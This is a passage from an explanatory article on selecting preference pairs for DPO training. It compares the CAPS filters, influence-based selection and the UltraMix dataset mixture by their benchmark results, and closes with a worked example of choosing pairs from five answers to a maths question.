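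The ratio can also miss an incidental difference that accompanies meeting the criterion. In another example, the criterion is to give several varied ways to say "thank you for your help". The chosen response lists about twice as many phrases as the rejected one, but the pair has a ratio of 1. A model trained on this pair could learn to vary its phrases or just to write longer lists.

### How much the CAPS filters contribute

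Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO separately on two CAPS datasets, one with 20,000 pairs built from general criteria and the other with about 6,000 pairs built from Chinese statutes. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can verify, and PLawBench tests practical legal work.

| Training data | IFBench, strict | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 41.3 |
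| HelpSteer3, 35,000 human-labelled pairs | 32.3 | 44.9 |
| Random pairs from the CAPS responses | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Pairs selected by overall quality only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Pairs selected by the criterion only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| Full CAPS | 35.0 | 47.9 |

The rows below HelpSteer3 all draw on the same responses, so comparing them with each other isolates the effect of the selection method. Comparing them with HelpSteer3 doesn't, because its prompts and responses differ too. Using both judges worked better than using either one alone. Random pairing was especially harmful in law, where fluent answers can rely on the wrong statute and random labels often mark them as preferred.

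Removing the steps one after another lowered the IFBench score from 35.0 to 33.0 without the ranking, then to 31.3 without the attribution ratio, and finally to 28.7 without the activation test. The PLawBench score fell from 47.9 to 47.0, 46.7 and 46.2 as the same steps were removed. IFBench scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies about 300 prompts, so the ranking improved the result on about six of them. These results come from a single training run, and differences that small could change in another.

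The filters mattered less for medical questions. Training on 2,000 CAPS pairs raised the HealthBench score from 41.5 to 45.3, but the score still reached 44.8 without the activation test and 44.6 without the attribution ratio. Training on HelpSteer3, which has many more pairs, gave about the same score as the full method, 45.2.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was used for both judges, so the two can share a bias even though only one is given the criterion. The team replaced the judge of overall quality with three other models on 50 pairs. The new attribution ratios had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 with the original ones, and 2% to 8% of the preferences reversed. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on which model judges overall quality, but 50 pairs is a small sample.

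The method also discards most of what it generates. The medical dataset's roughly 2,000 pairs required 896,320 responses, about 450 per pair, and 5.4 million judge calls. The team estimates the cost at $1,600 to $1,900, which is modest for a dataset but would rise with a more expensive judge.

### Pairs that suit one model and not another

A good pair is unlikely to be good for every model, but a score that depends only on the two responses is the same for all of them. A model that never makes a common error learns nothing from a pair that corrects it. Even DCRM partly depends on the model, because its log-probability difference is computed with the reference model. For the same Mistral pairs, that difference averaged 159 with LLaMA-2 and 245 with Gemma-2B.

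Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate a pair's value from its influence on other pairs. Ideally, one would train the model with and without the pair and compare the results on a validation set. That would take a separate training run for every pair, so they approximate it with

$$\mathrm{IF}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d),$$

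where $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs. The result is positive if a small training step on $d$ would also lower the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group. Training on the middle group steadily lowered the loss on separate test pairs. The high-influence group lowered it at first but later raised it, and the low-influence group raised it. The researchers conclude that the highest-influence pairs lead the model to overfit, widening the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others.

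Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Two cheaper measures together took about 5 minutes:

- the loss difference, which is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation pairs
- the pair's implicit reward margin under the current model

The selection method keeps pairs in the middle range on both criteria. A very low margin means the model strongly disagrees with the label, perhaps because the label is wrong, and a very high one means it has little left to learn from the pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval against each model before preference training. Each selected set contains 64% of the original dataset.

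| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Selected by the model-based method | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Only the pairs that method dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen here, and the model-based selection did best. But for Qwen, a rival method that built new pairs from the model's own samples reached 74.1%, so generating suitable pairs can be better than searching an existing dataset for them.

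Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair that helps one model can harm another. They note that the method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. This supports their conclusion only indirectly, because the method uses each model's own probabilities and so would select somewhat different pairs even if each pair were equally useful to every model. Training Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on those selected for Llama, would test the claim more directly.

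### Filters that change the mix of tasks

Selection also affects what a dataset covers. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares five public preference datasets by training the same models on each with the same settings. TuluDPO, the largest general-purpose set, gave the best average over 14 benchmarks, raising a Llama-3.1-8B model from 50.1 to 54.0. A code-only dataset raised the average to just 50.2 but gave the best coding scores.

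The researchers then used a reward model to score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, the chosen response outscored the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They built a new mixture, UltraMix, from pairs with a clear prompt and a chosen response that outscored the rejected one and was not among the lowest-scoring in its dataset.

The first version had 170,000 pairs and averaged 54.2, barely above TuluDPO. It scored lower on IFEval and coding, apparently because the filters had removed too many reasoning problems and requests for information. The team added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, which raised the average to 55.4, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, some with less polished prompts, which raised it to 56.0. The final mixture had 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. It also scored higher than all five original datasets when used to train seven other starting models.

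A test on HelpSteer3 compares two of the filters. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered the average benchmark score by 0.9 points with Llama and 0.6 with Qwen. Keeping only the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label raised it by 0.5 with Llama and 0.3 with Qwen. (These changes are recalculated from the two groups of benchmarks because the paper's averages don't match them.) The gap filter probably discarded more data, which may explain part of its poor result. Still, the results suggest that it's better to check that the label is correct before selecting for a wide gap.

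### A worked selection from five answers

Suppose the prompt is "How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7? Explain your answer." The smallest is 105 and the largest is 994, so there are $(994-105)/7 + 1 = 128$. A builder has five answers:

| Answer | Content | Correct | Judge's score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full explanation, checks the endpoints | Yes | 9 | 260 |
| B | Full explanation, slightly less clear | Yes | 8 | 250 |
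| C | Clear explanation, but forgets to add 1 and gets 127 | No | 6 | 220 |
| D | "128", with no explanation | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| E | Counts every multiple up to 999 and gets 142 | No | 2 | 60 |

Five answers make ten possible pairs, and different rules pick different ones:

| Rule | Pair | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gap in the judge's scores | A over E | The gap is 7, but A is 200 tokens longer |
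| Closest lengths | A over B | They differ by 10 tokens, but both are right |
| Score gap divided by length difference plus 1 | A over B | $1/11 = 0.091$ is the highest ratio |
| The same ratio, with a minimum gap of 2 | A over C | $3/41 = 0.073$ is the highest ratio left |
| Right over wrong, closest lengths | B over C | They differ by 30 tokens |
| Smaller of the criterion gap and overall gap, within CAPS's limits | A over C | The smaller gap is 3, against 2 for B over C |

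The ratio in the third and fourth rows is a simplified version of DCRM that replaces its two distances with length difference. Without a minimum gap, it selects two correct answers that are almost equally good. For the CAPS rule, suppose the criterion is correctness and right answers score 9 while wrong ones score 2, so every right-over-wrong pair has a criterion gap of 7. A over E and B over E fail because their overall gaps are wider than 5, and D is too poor to be a chosen response.

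A correctness check alone would also allow D over C, but the judge would prefer C because it explains its method and D does not. Neither label makes a good pair for this prompt, because D over C teaches the model to leave out the explanation and C over D teaches it to prefer a wrong result.

A over C is the best of the ten for teaching correctness. The chosen answer is excellent, the rejected one contains a specific and believable error, and the lengths are similar. B over C is a close second, and would be the better choice if the rest of the dataset already leaned toward longer chosen responses. Either pair is most useful if the model being trained sometimes fails to add 1. If it always gets such problems right, the builder should use another prompt instead.

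The builder can also make a new pair by adding the missing 1 to answer C and using the corrected version as the chosen response. Because the correction comes at the end, few shared tokens follow it, which limits likelihood displacement.
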